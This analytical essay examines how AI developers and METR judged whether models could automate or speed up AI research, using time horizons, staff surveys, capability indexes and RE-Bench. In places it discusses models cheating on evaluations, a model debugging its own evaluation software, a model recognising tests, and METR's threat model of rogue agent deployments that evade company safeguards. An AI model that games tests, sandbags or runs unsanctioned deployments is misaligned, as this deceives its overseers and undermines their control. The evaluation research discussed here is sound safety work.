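Opus 4.5 also came close to Anthropic's lower checkpoint, the software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic's policy had set no pass rate, but in the card Anthropic required more than half. Opus 4.5 solved 21 of the 45 SWE-bench problems Anthropic used, each of which takes over an hour. METR's estimate suggests a slightly better result, because a model with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes should complete more than half of four-hour tasks. The difference had no practical effect, since Anthropic had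 already begun testing for the full threshold and was running Opus 4.5 under the stricter security standard.

Anthropic said it relied on its staff instead of writing more tasks because it expected leading models to solve all the short, well-defined tasks that experts can, and to struggle mainly with much longer projects and work that involves other people. It thought a representative set of such tasks might cost more and work less well than measuring AI's effect on research inside the company. This worry is reasonable and also applies to METR's suite.

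Anthropic also made the threshold less important. Under its policy at the time, a model that reached AI R&D-4 needed to be covered by the security standard already in force and by a written case that the risks from a misaligned model were acceptable. With Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report that would meet the second requirement for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A mistaken verdict on whether a model had reached AI R&D-4 would then change little about what Anthropic had to do. This was a sensible way to handle a threshold nobody can measure well. But Anthropic later used the verdict as its main reason for telling the public that the risk from automated research was very low.

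### Asking the staff

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic recruited 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest internal users of its coding tool, Claude Code. Each spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks. Anthropic would rule out the threshold if fewer than half of them thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median estimate of its productivity boost was below threefold.

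None of the 18 thought the model had crossed the threshold, though two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with caveats. The median estimate was a 100% improvement, or a doubling. The mean was 220%, or a factor of 3.2, which would have failed the test if Anthropic had used it. The median is the better choice with so few people, because one or two very high answers can raise a mean a lot. The other condition was lenient, because Anthropic would still have ruled the threshold out if eight of the 18 had said the model could replace a junior colleague.

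The survey became more important for Opus 4.6 because the model had roughly reached the pass marks on Anthropic's tasks. Anthropic relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and on the survey, which covered 16 staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

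Five respondents had at first given a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic also acknowledged in the card that some respondents thought Opus 4.6 might already be close to the threshold with powerful enough tools. An experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on the kernel task, which supports their view.

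In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi was alarmed that Anthropic, whose rule-out tests no longer worked, had released the model based on a staff survey. He still thought the release decision was correct and that every other developer's system was worse.

### METR's review

METR could examine the survey because it had been reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports, another kind of document, which covers all of the company's models and gives the full argument for why their risks are acceptable. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published that October, covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6 and listed its own time-horizon estimate for the model among the evidence.

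Two months later came METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The section under review, from February 2026, argued that there was very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Anthropic's argument went roughly like this:

1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
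2. It therefore can't fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is an early proxy for other dangerous fields, so the model can't automate those either.
4. Without full automation, the risk is low.

The survey was the main support for the opening claim, but METR thought it provided little support. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so people who put the chance at 1% and at 49% would have given the same answer. Even a unanimous result from honest, well-informed staff therefore can't establish that the chance is very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

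METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately, since the developers in its own trial had misjudged how AI tools affected their speed. It was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time with a model could estimate the most it might achieve with better tools.

Several details of the survey might have pushed answers towards low risk. It opened by telling staff that it was a main input to ruling the next safety level in or out. The crucial question was under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied higher risk. METR called these problems minor. It saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but had no reason to think they put strong pressure on anyone. METR also considered the sample size of 16 a minor problem. I expect adding respondents would help very little while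 the lowest answer option still covers everything up to 50%.

METR also found a factual error. Anthropic had counted one of the five people it contacted as a no, but that person never directly answered the question. The accurate result was fifteen answers below 50% and one missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this, so it published a second version of its review that allows for the correction. METR (2026) asks readers to use the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

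The remaining objections would apply even to a perfect survey. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, AI research would not be fully automated, but AI progress might still speed up enormously. METR pointed out that this could cause the same dangers. METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early proxy for other fields, though it thought the assumption was probably right.

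### How the horizons entered the argument

METR "would likely disagree" that the risk was very low based on the evidence in the Risk Report alone, but it agreed with that conclusion because of other evidence, including the results of its own evaluations. The model had also been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

METR lists its time-horizon estimates for Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as evidence that informed its impressions, though it had not collected them for the review. It does not give the estimates or explain how much they influenced its impressions.

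The reasoning was probably that a 12-hour horizon is less than a third of the 40-hour level at which METR had said it would start to worry about GPT-5. However, the margin is much smaller than GPT-5's. Opus 4.6 would need fewer than two more doublings to reach 40 hours, which would take about seven months at one doubling every four months.

The horizons therefore count to some extent as evidence about risk, because METR needed outside results to accept a claim about danger. But they supported METR's conclusion in May, and Anthropic had launched the model in February. At launch, nobody had months of public use to draw on, and METR had not yet published its estimate. Anthropic had evidence beyond the survey and privately shared some of it with METR, including analysis of internal use, results from its capability index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this useful but insufficient.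 Anthropic seems to have reached the right conclusion before it had enough evidence to convince METR.

### The capability index and its slope

By the release of Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic no longer relied on its task tests for the decision. The model beat the top human mark on all but two of them, and Anthropic included the results only for comparison with earlier models. Its revised policy now required it to assess two conditions, whether its models could replace its entire research staff and whether AI was making progress about twice as fast. The second condition covers the possibility that METR thought the February argument had missed.

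Anthropic measures the pace of progress with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI created the original index to combine many benchmarks into one number per model. Anthropic uses its own benchmark results, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

The index relies on item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who have sat different papers. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

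score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a · (c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer finds the values of all three that best fit the whole table of results. For example, suppose a benchmark has d = 150 and a = 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 would score about 12%, one at 150 would score 50%, and one at 162 would score about 77%.

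The curve has the same shape as METR's, but difficulty in the AECI depends on how badly capable models do on a benchmark, not on how many hours the tasks take humans. The points therefore have no meaning outside the index. Anthropic fixes the scale by giving Claude Sonnet 3.5, from June 2024, a score of 130.

Opus 5 scored 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), based on 40 benchmarks. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), based on 67. The index doesn't require results from every benchmark to score a model. Anthropic treats the two scores as indistinguishable, which is reasonable because their intervals overlap heavily.

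The slope matters more than any single score. Anthropic plots its leading models by date, fits a straight line to those that came before Mythos Preview, and compares the slope of recent progress with the slope of that line. To use invented numbers again, if the frontier had been rising by 12 points a year and then rose by 24, the ratio would be two. On the index's scale, one year would then bring as much progress as two years used to, which is close to the wording of Anthropic's threshold.

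Anthropic had already seen the slope change with Mythos Preview. Opus 5 was the first Opus model to score above the old line, but Anthropic did not see a further change and called the picture "not conclusive". Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because it does not count the model as a frontier model, which is a little odd given that Opus 5 has the highest score Anthropic has measured. Leaving it out probably didn't hide an acceleration, though, since Opus 5 scored less than one point above Mythos 5.

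A slope of this kind is fairly weak evidence about a doubling in the pace of progress. The interval for Opus 5 is more than nine points wide, while half a year of progress at 12 points a year would be only six points. Anthropic computes the interval by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so it mainly reflects the choice of benchmarks. Twice the slope also means twice the pace only if a point represents the same amount of progress at 160 as at 130, which is hard to check. Finally, the slope shows an acceleration only after it has been under way for a while. METR had asked in its review for earlier indicators, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and in research spending.

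The slope also can't show why progress sped up, because better chips, more money or a human researcher's good idea could all raise it. Anthropic addresses this with internal measures that combine staff estimates of productivity with data on how much of its research output involves AI. It found a meaningful speed-up, mostly in engineering and less in research judgement, but not a sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. It publishes only some of these measures, for competitive reasons.

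To judge whether Opus 5 could replace its staff, Anthropic again relied mainly on people's impressions. Its researchers had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, particularly the senior ones. Section 2.3 does not give a number of respondents or any questions. METR could criticize the Opus 4.6 survey because Anthropic had described it and shared the questions.

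### Comparison with a time horizon

METR's horizons are the easiest of these measures for outsiders to check. METR publishes its method and an interval for each estimate, and it can measure a released model without relying on the developer's results. Epoch's public index offers a rough check on the AECI, but no outsider can reproduce Anthropic's figure without Anthropic's internal results. Outsiders can't rerun a staff survey. Anthropic's own tests carry a further risk. Anthropic disclosed that, under time pressure, it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating the model. Anthropic did not think this had caused a significant problem, but a misaligned model could exploit the arrangement.

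Anthropic's survey evidence bears more directly on the thresholds than METR's estimates do. Anthropic asked its staff about the job of a researcher there, which they know well, while METR's well-defined software tasks are less like that job. But this directness is less useful because the survey answers can't distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

A time horizon would have been useful for Opus 4.5 despite that distance. Anthropic argued that the model would lack the coherence a junior researcher maintains over several weeks. A 40-hour week is more than eight times METR's estimate for the model, which is good independent support for that argument. The support is weaker for Opus 4.6, because a week is only a little over three times its horizon.

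METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, which doesn't rule out a week or a month. Anthropic's task tests had reached the same point about half a year earlier. The AECI should remain useful for longer, because Anthropic can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. Staff surveys have no fixed ceiling, but Anthropic expects their results to become "substantially more ambiguous". METR's horizon stopped providing an upper limit when an independent one would have been most valuable, because Anthropic saw the slope of the AECI change with Mythos Preview.

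## Claude Opus 5.5: a METR section about research acceleration, September 2026

By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, METR could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research no longer mentioned task length. METR instead tested the new model to find out how much faster AI makes Anthropic's research. Anthropic included METR's summary in the system card, and METR republished it on 22 September. In the list of evaluations on METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, this evaluation is the first on an Anthropic model since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025.

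### Two questions and five tasks

METR had ten business days of access. It asked whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model.

An evaluator can partly answer the first question by giving the model research tasks. METR used five, including a test of how well the model rates conceptual arguments and a contest to speed up the training of a small language model on a limited budget.

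Both are closer to a researcher's job than most of METR's time-horizon tasks. The model has a limited budget, so it has to choose which experiments to run, as Anthropic's own researchers do. A faster training method is also the kind of discovery that improves models without more computing power. Rating arguments requires research judgement, where Anthropic had seen less of a speed-up from AI than in engineering. But five tasks cover little of what a laboratory does, and a good score on them can't be converted into a number of months saved.

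Testing the model can't answer the second question, which concerns what happened at Anthropic over the preceding months. Answering it requires the company's records of its staff, computing power and earlier models. The blogger thezvi reports that the Opus 5.5 card estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. That is a lower bound, so it can't rule out a doubling, which is Anthropic's threshold.

### Why a horizon no longer fitted the question

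A short time horizon can show that a model couldn't replace Anthropic's research staff, since replacing them would require finishing week-long projects. It is much less relevant to the other condition in Anthropic's policy, a doubling of the pace of progress. That pace depends on how many copies of a model Anthropic runs, how well its staff use them, and how long they wait for experiments to finish.

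A laboratory might therefore double its pace of research without full automation, a possibility METR had raised in May. Conversely, a model with a month-long horizon might speed up research very little if the laboratory lacked the computing power to test its ideas.

METR could in principle estimate the rate of progress from time horizons by comparing successive models. If the doubling time fell from seven months to three and a half, progress on that scale would be twice as fast. But METR's tasks are too short to give good estimates for the newest models, and the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much cheating can distort an estimate. In its current advice on loss of control, METR recommends analysing how much automation is accelerating a developer's progress, along with the developer's internal incidents and whether its agents could do serious harm undetected.

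Acceleration is harder for outsiders to measure than a horizon, because they need access to results from models the laboratory hasn't released.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR already had much of that access when it tested Opus 5.5. It worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae, and published its findings on 5 November. Meanwhile, Anthropic's own estimates were approaching a doubling.

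| Date in 2026 | Source of the estimate | Pace of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Less than 2 times |
| September | Opus 5.5 card | At least 1.5 times |
| October | Haiku 5.5 card | About 1.7 times |
| November | METR, using Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| November | METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |

These estimates are based on different evidence, so the table doesn't show that the pace rose from month to month. In August, Anthropic also said it had become less confident that AI had not doubled the speed of its work, because its task-based tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026).

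Infobae and thezvi both give 1.7 as the acceleration in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Haiku 5.5」発表 API料金最大90％減、性能も向上* (2026) describes Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic announced on 7 October, as a small, cheap model for jobs such as summarising and classifying text. The 1.7 figure is about Anthropic's progress as a company and is almost no evidence of what Haiku 5.5 can do.

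METR had far more information for its own study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and the efficiency of training methods, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. METR wrote roughly 100 pages, from which Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

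The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. Since October 2025, scores had risen at 1.9 times the previous rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as the period "between October 2023 and October 2025".

METR concluded more broadly that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the index's interval because METR based it on all the evidence, including how well the index reflects real ability.

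According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

### What the unreleased models add

METR's estimate on the index is higher than the one in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, the codenames METR received. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

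The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error, but the unreleased models matter because they continue the faster trend. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic had made one large jump with Mythos and then returned to its old pace. A single jump and a lasting acceleration look much the same for the first few months, so only later models can distinguish them, and the unreleased models make the single jump a poor explanation. However, outsiders can't test these models, which are the most important data points.

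METR identified several ways the estimate could be wrong. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on these than on other tasks. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. But the estimate will soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research.

METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, though Infobae notes that METR considered this share very uncertain. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply started adding training compute at a faster rate. Causes other than AI use probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, with some signs that it would soon do more on its own.

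METR also looked for limits that might stop the acceleration during the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or computing power for experiments. It found no strong evidence of such a limit. But its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, so this is one of its less secure findings.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling the output of each researcher. Ajeya Cotra explains why in a post on her own blog, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She starts from the two things that make a model more capable: the computing power used to train it, and better methods that get more out of the same computing power. Multiplying the two gives effective compute.

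When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. If methods contribute growth m and computing power contributes growth c, the total is m + c. If the total doubles while c stays the same, methods must contribute 2m + c, which is 2 + c/m times as much as before. That is 3 times as much if the two contributed equally before, or 2.5 times if computing power contributed half as much as methods. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

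Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple economic formula in which progress on methods grows with the square root of labour and the square root of experiments. Without more computing power for experiments, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast to find better methods two to three times as fast.

Cotra then raises her estimate to about tenfold, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves quickly. Human hiring continues at roughly its old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help to maintain the new pace.

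By the same formula of Cotra's, doubling researchers' output would make the discovery of methods about 1.4 times as fast and overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, considered Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Under his assumptions, including that a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his analysis.

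Anthropic's staff report far larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cotra thinks the 12-fold figure fits her own estimate surprisingly well, but the agreement is weak support for either number. She calls hers very uncertain, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't carry over to the whole company.

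In August 2025, METR had thought GPT-5 unlikely to exceed this same tenfold speed-up. If Cotra is roughly right, Anthropic's researchers reached it within about 15 months. METR's time-horizon tasks could not have given precise warning, because they are too short to measure a 40-hour horizon, the level at which METR would have started to worry.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Cotra concludes from METR's study that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold, because progress was about twice as fast and AI was plausibly the reason. METR was more cautious in a separate review, also published on 5 November, of Anthropic's August risk report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, describes that review and quotes Anthropic's later statements.

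In August Anthropic had put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which saw the private version of the report, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but said most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

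With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is too small to measure. The answer depends more on what Anthropic compares its current pace with. Zinner explains that the policy uses two comparisons, one of which is with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. METR compared the current pace with the rate over a whole earlier period. If part of that period was faster than the rest, the policy's comparison gives a lower number. For example, 1.9 falls to about 1.65 if the earlier pace was 15% above METR's baseline.

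The policy also compares Anthropic's progress with what the company would expect today without significant help from AI. METR's estimates allow a rough calculation. If progress is 1.9 times the old rate and AI causes 80% of the 0.9 increase, other causes account for 0.18, so Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times the old rate without AI. Its actual pace is about 1.6 times that. To reach a doubling on this comparison, progress would have to be about 2.7 times the old rate, close to the top of METR's interval.

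Cotra's reading is therefore possible, but the published evidence doesn't establish it. On either of the policy's comparisons, METR's central estimate probably falls somewhat short of a doubling. But the threshold is also met if Anthropic expects a doubling that it hasn't yet observed. That case is easier to argue because AI's share of the research is growing and METR found no clear limit on further acceleration.

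On the day METR published its study, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In his statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

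Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, first gave its answer in documents for investors. On 2 November it warned in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Zinner, it amended the prospectus on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It said the determination did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

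One day before that amendment, Anthropic had said in the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. This makes a system card an awkward place to report on the threshold, because Anthropic can truthfully say in each card that the model has not met it while the company as a whole does.

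Basing the decision on an expectation is sensible, given how far the index lags behind the research. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts for future models were among the material that METR could not publish.

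Meeting the threshold triggers Anthropic's plans for closer oversight. The company intends to record critical development activity and use AI to watch for threats from insiders, including the AI systems themselves. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and further risk reports with outside review. In the November amendment, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of its determination. In the policy, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

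## Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Amazon: what their launch documents report

Google and Amazon also used METR's work to assess their 2025 models, but neither estimated a time horizon. Both tested whether their models could automate AI research by giving them problems from RE-Bench, the set of eight-hour machine-learning research tasks in METR's time-horizon suite. The table compares the two companies' documents with Meta's, and the last column shows whether METR had added the model to its tracker by 2 September 2026.

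| Model | Document | Mention of METR | METR tasks used | Time horizon printed | METR's tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model card, version of 9 May 2025 | Once, for its scoring method | Five RE-Bench problems | No | Not in the log |
| Nova Premier | Risk evaluation, mid-2025 | Yes, as outside reviewer | RE-Bench | No | Not in the log |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Safety framework report, November 2025 | Yes, for its scaffold | Five RE-Bench problems | No | Added 3 February 2026 |
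| Muse Spark | Safety report, 28 April 2026 | None in the summary or scorecards | None in the scorecards | None in the summary or scorecards | Not in the log |

### Google's use of METR's research problems

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that the company still hadn't published a model card for it. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) mentions METR once, in a note that Google had recalculated its RE-Bench results "using METR's methodology". Google thus ran the test itself, with METR's problems and scoring method.

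Google used five of the seven problems because the other two need internet access, which it doesn't allow in these tests. A score of 1 matches a good human-written solution, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.73. Elsewhere in the card, Google puts the model's average performance at roughly 10% to 30% of human experts'. The two figures use different measures, and the higher one probably reflects the model's best attempts.

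Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the method in more detail. Google runs the model 24 times on each problem, repeatedly draws sets of 16 from those attempts, and takes the best score in each set. It makes an exception for one problem, where the model has no access to its score and so couldn't pick out its best attempt.

A score based on a model's best attempt can be much higher than the success rate used to calculate a time horizon, which counts every attempt. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has a success rate of 10%, but its chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Scoring the best attempt is sensible for a safety test because anyone with enough computing power can run a model many times and keep the best result. For the same reason, a low best-attempt score is more reassuring than a low average.

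For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the results with two thresholds for AI research: full automation at a competitive cost, and a substantial acceleration of AI progress, for example to twice the 2020 to 2024 rate. Google had no dedicated test for acceleration. It answered "Likely no" for that threshold, arguing that a model so far behind experts on RE-Bench probably couldn't speed up any significant part of the research process.

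This argument is stronger for automation than for acceleration. A model that can't solve an eight-hour research problem by itself can't replace a research team, but it might still save the team time. METR later found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly as an assistant, and a test of unaided work can miss this kind of speed-up. Google's conclusion was probably still right, because the models Anthropic was using were far stronger than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

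Gemini 3 Pro roughly doubled the earlier models' scores on two of the five problems, but Google still found its combined score "substantially below the alert threshold". Google sets alert thresholds well below the dangerous level to leave room for whatever it develops before its next round of tests. METR's margin for GPT-5 and its near successors had the same purpose. But Google doesn't give a number for the AI research alert threshold, so readers can't tell how much room was left.

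Google also handled shortcuts differently from METR. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, two of them by an unintended route. Google's experts judged that the model could probably have solved both properly, so Google counted them as successes. This approach gives a higher estimate of the model's ability than METR's rule of scoring clear cheating as failure, so it is safer for ruling out danger.

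Outside evaluators tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research and found it more capable than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent at complex sabotage with many steps. Google doesn't name the evaluators, so readers can't tell whether METR was one of them.

Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the card for the later Gemini 4 Argon as updated on 13 October 2026. The company's product page describes monitors that follow Argon's reasoning and actions and stop it when necessary. Google DeepMind is also isolating its test environments before high-risk training or evaluations. These safeguards limit what the model can do in practice, and none depends on a measured task length.

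### METR's review of Amazon's Nova Premier

METR had a larger role in Amazon's assessment. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon’s Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues name METR as the independent auditor for automated AI research. Amazon's threshold in this area is a system that can "replace human researchers and fully automate" the development of AI models that pose severe risks.

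Amazon ran the tests and METR reviewed the results. METR read the full transcripts for six RE-Bench tasks and rescored the submissions by hand, after removing faults caused by the scaffold. Every solution either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. METR thought more runs would almost certainly strengthen this finding.

METR's verdict is plainer than Amazon's account of the same kind of work. In one task, Nova Premier had to repair a damaged language model. Its submission crashed and received no score, and Krishna and colleagues wrote that Nova Premier had "prioritized rapid iteration over exhaustive debugging". In another, it had to build a text predictor without certain standard software components. Amazon called the predictor's loss of about 7.84 stable and consistent with the starting model. In the usual units, that loss means the predictor typically gave the correct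 word or word fragment a probability of about 1 in 2,500, so it was close to useless.

METR also reviewed logs from simulations in which several copies of Nova Premier worked together or competed. Amazon's automated judges had flagged behaviour in 56% of these scenarios, compared with 33% for the earlier Nova Pro. METR looked for early signs of sabotage, cheating or strategic deception and found none. Amazon had left its safety filters on during these trials. Because blocked answers can make a model look weaker or better behaved than it is, METR recommended repeating some of the tests without the filters.

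METR concluded that Nova Premier had not crossed Amazon's threshold, and that better prompting or modest further training would probably not change this. Here METR directly judged whether a model had crossed its developer's own threshold, which it had not done for GPT-5. It didn't need a time horizon, because reading the model's failed attempts was enough to show that it was too weak to automate research. For a model that solved some of the problems, METR would have needed a way to judge how close it was to the threshold.

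Readers have only Amazon's account of this review. OpenAI linked its summaries to METR's full reports, but Amazon's reference list includes no METR report on Nova Premier. The only other evidence of the relationship is in Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, which thanks METR by name.

### Meta and xAI

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* includes the acceleration of AI development in a wider category called loss of control. Meta worries that AI might advance faster than the company can evaluate it. Meta concluded that Muse Spark's abilities were too limited for the "sustained, creative, long-horizon work" that could cause this.

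That is partly a claim about how long a task the model can handle, so a time horizon would have been relevant. Meta's scorecard instead gives two tests of machine-learning research and engineering, and Muse Spark came last of four models on both. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it scored 15.8, compared with 52.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. On AIRS-Bench it scored 64.8, and Opus 4.6 scored 74.1.

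Meta warns that Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have memorized winning solutions to some MLE-bench competitions, which would exaggerate their lead over Muse Spark. Muse Spark's time horizon was probably shorter than the roughly 12 hours METR estimated for Opus 4.6, but two benchmarks are weak evidence for that.

Apollo Research, which Meta names as an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any other model it had examined. Meta investigated and found signs of changed behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous capabilities. That is some reassurance that the model didn't deliberately do badly on the research tests.

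xAI organises its documents around two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. It used this division in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and kept it in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). For Grok 4.20, xAI also assessed dangerous capabilities in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is not one of the three, so this assessment has no obvious place for a time horizon. A horizon could inform the loss-of-control assessment, but xAI describes that as a measurement of the model's behaviour.

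METR measured Grok 4, and the figure in circulation is about 1 hour 50 minutes on the original suite, which would put the model between o3 and GPT-5. METR added Grok 4 to its tracker on 20 July 2025, a month before the latest date on xAI's card, so xAI could have cited the estimate.

Google could not cite published METR time-horizon estimates for Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro at launch. METR added the first 77 days after the date of its model card and the second 55 days after.

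### One report on four companies

Google and Meta also took part in a different kind of assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using AI agents internally. METR had allowed any company to withdraw without public notice, so the absence of xAI and Amazon doesn't show whether METR invited them or whether they started and then left.

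Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Each also shared confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI was progressing. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which appears to be a machine-generated summary, the companies answered a detailed questionnaire. Such information can also help METR evaluate a single launch. For example, OpenAI updated its answers for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

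METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means (the harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could get past the company's safeguards). METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one hard to shut down. It expected this to change substantially within months.

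A time horizon is evidence only about what agents are able to do. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), another summary of the same kind, gives the agents' horizon as "2+ days" and adds that they had saturated METR's current tasks. Two eight-hour working days are 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above that point. The figure therefore probably reflects the limit of the test, and the agents' real horizon could be much longer. If "2+ days" instead means at least 48 hours, the horizon would already be above METR's 40-hour level of concern.

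The same summary gives one horizon for agents in general, with no separate values for public and unreleased models or for each company. METR says it tried not to invite prominent comparisons between companies, so readers probably can't tell whether Google's best internal model was ahead of its public one. URIBurner also reports that 16% of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. If a model passed half of the hard tasks, scoring the cheating runs as failures would lower its pass rate to 42%. Cheating had a larger effect on the estimates for Sol, but this drop is enough to matter when the pass rate is near 50%.

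A system card covers a single launch, but METR's report covers a period, so it can include models that a company uses internally but may not release for months, if ever. METR had complained that its evaluation of GPT-5 came too late to prevent harm from internal use, and regular company-wide assessments address that problem more directly than earlier access to each launch. They also cover a company's monitoring and security, which can matter as much as the model's abilities. The assessment period ended about six weeks before Meta's safety report on Muse Spark.

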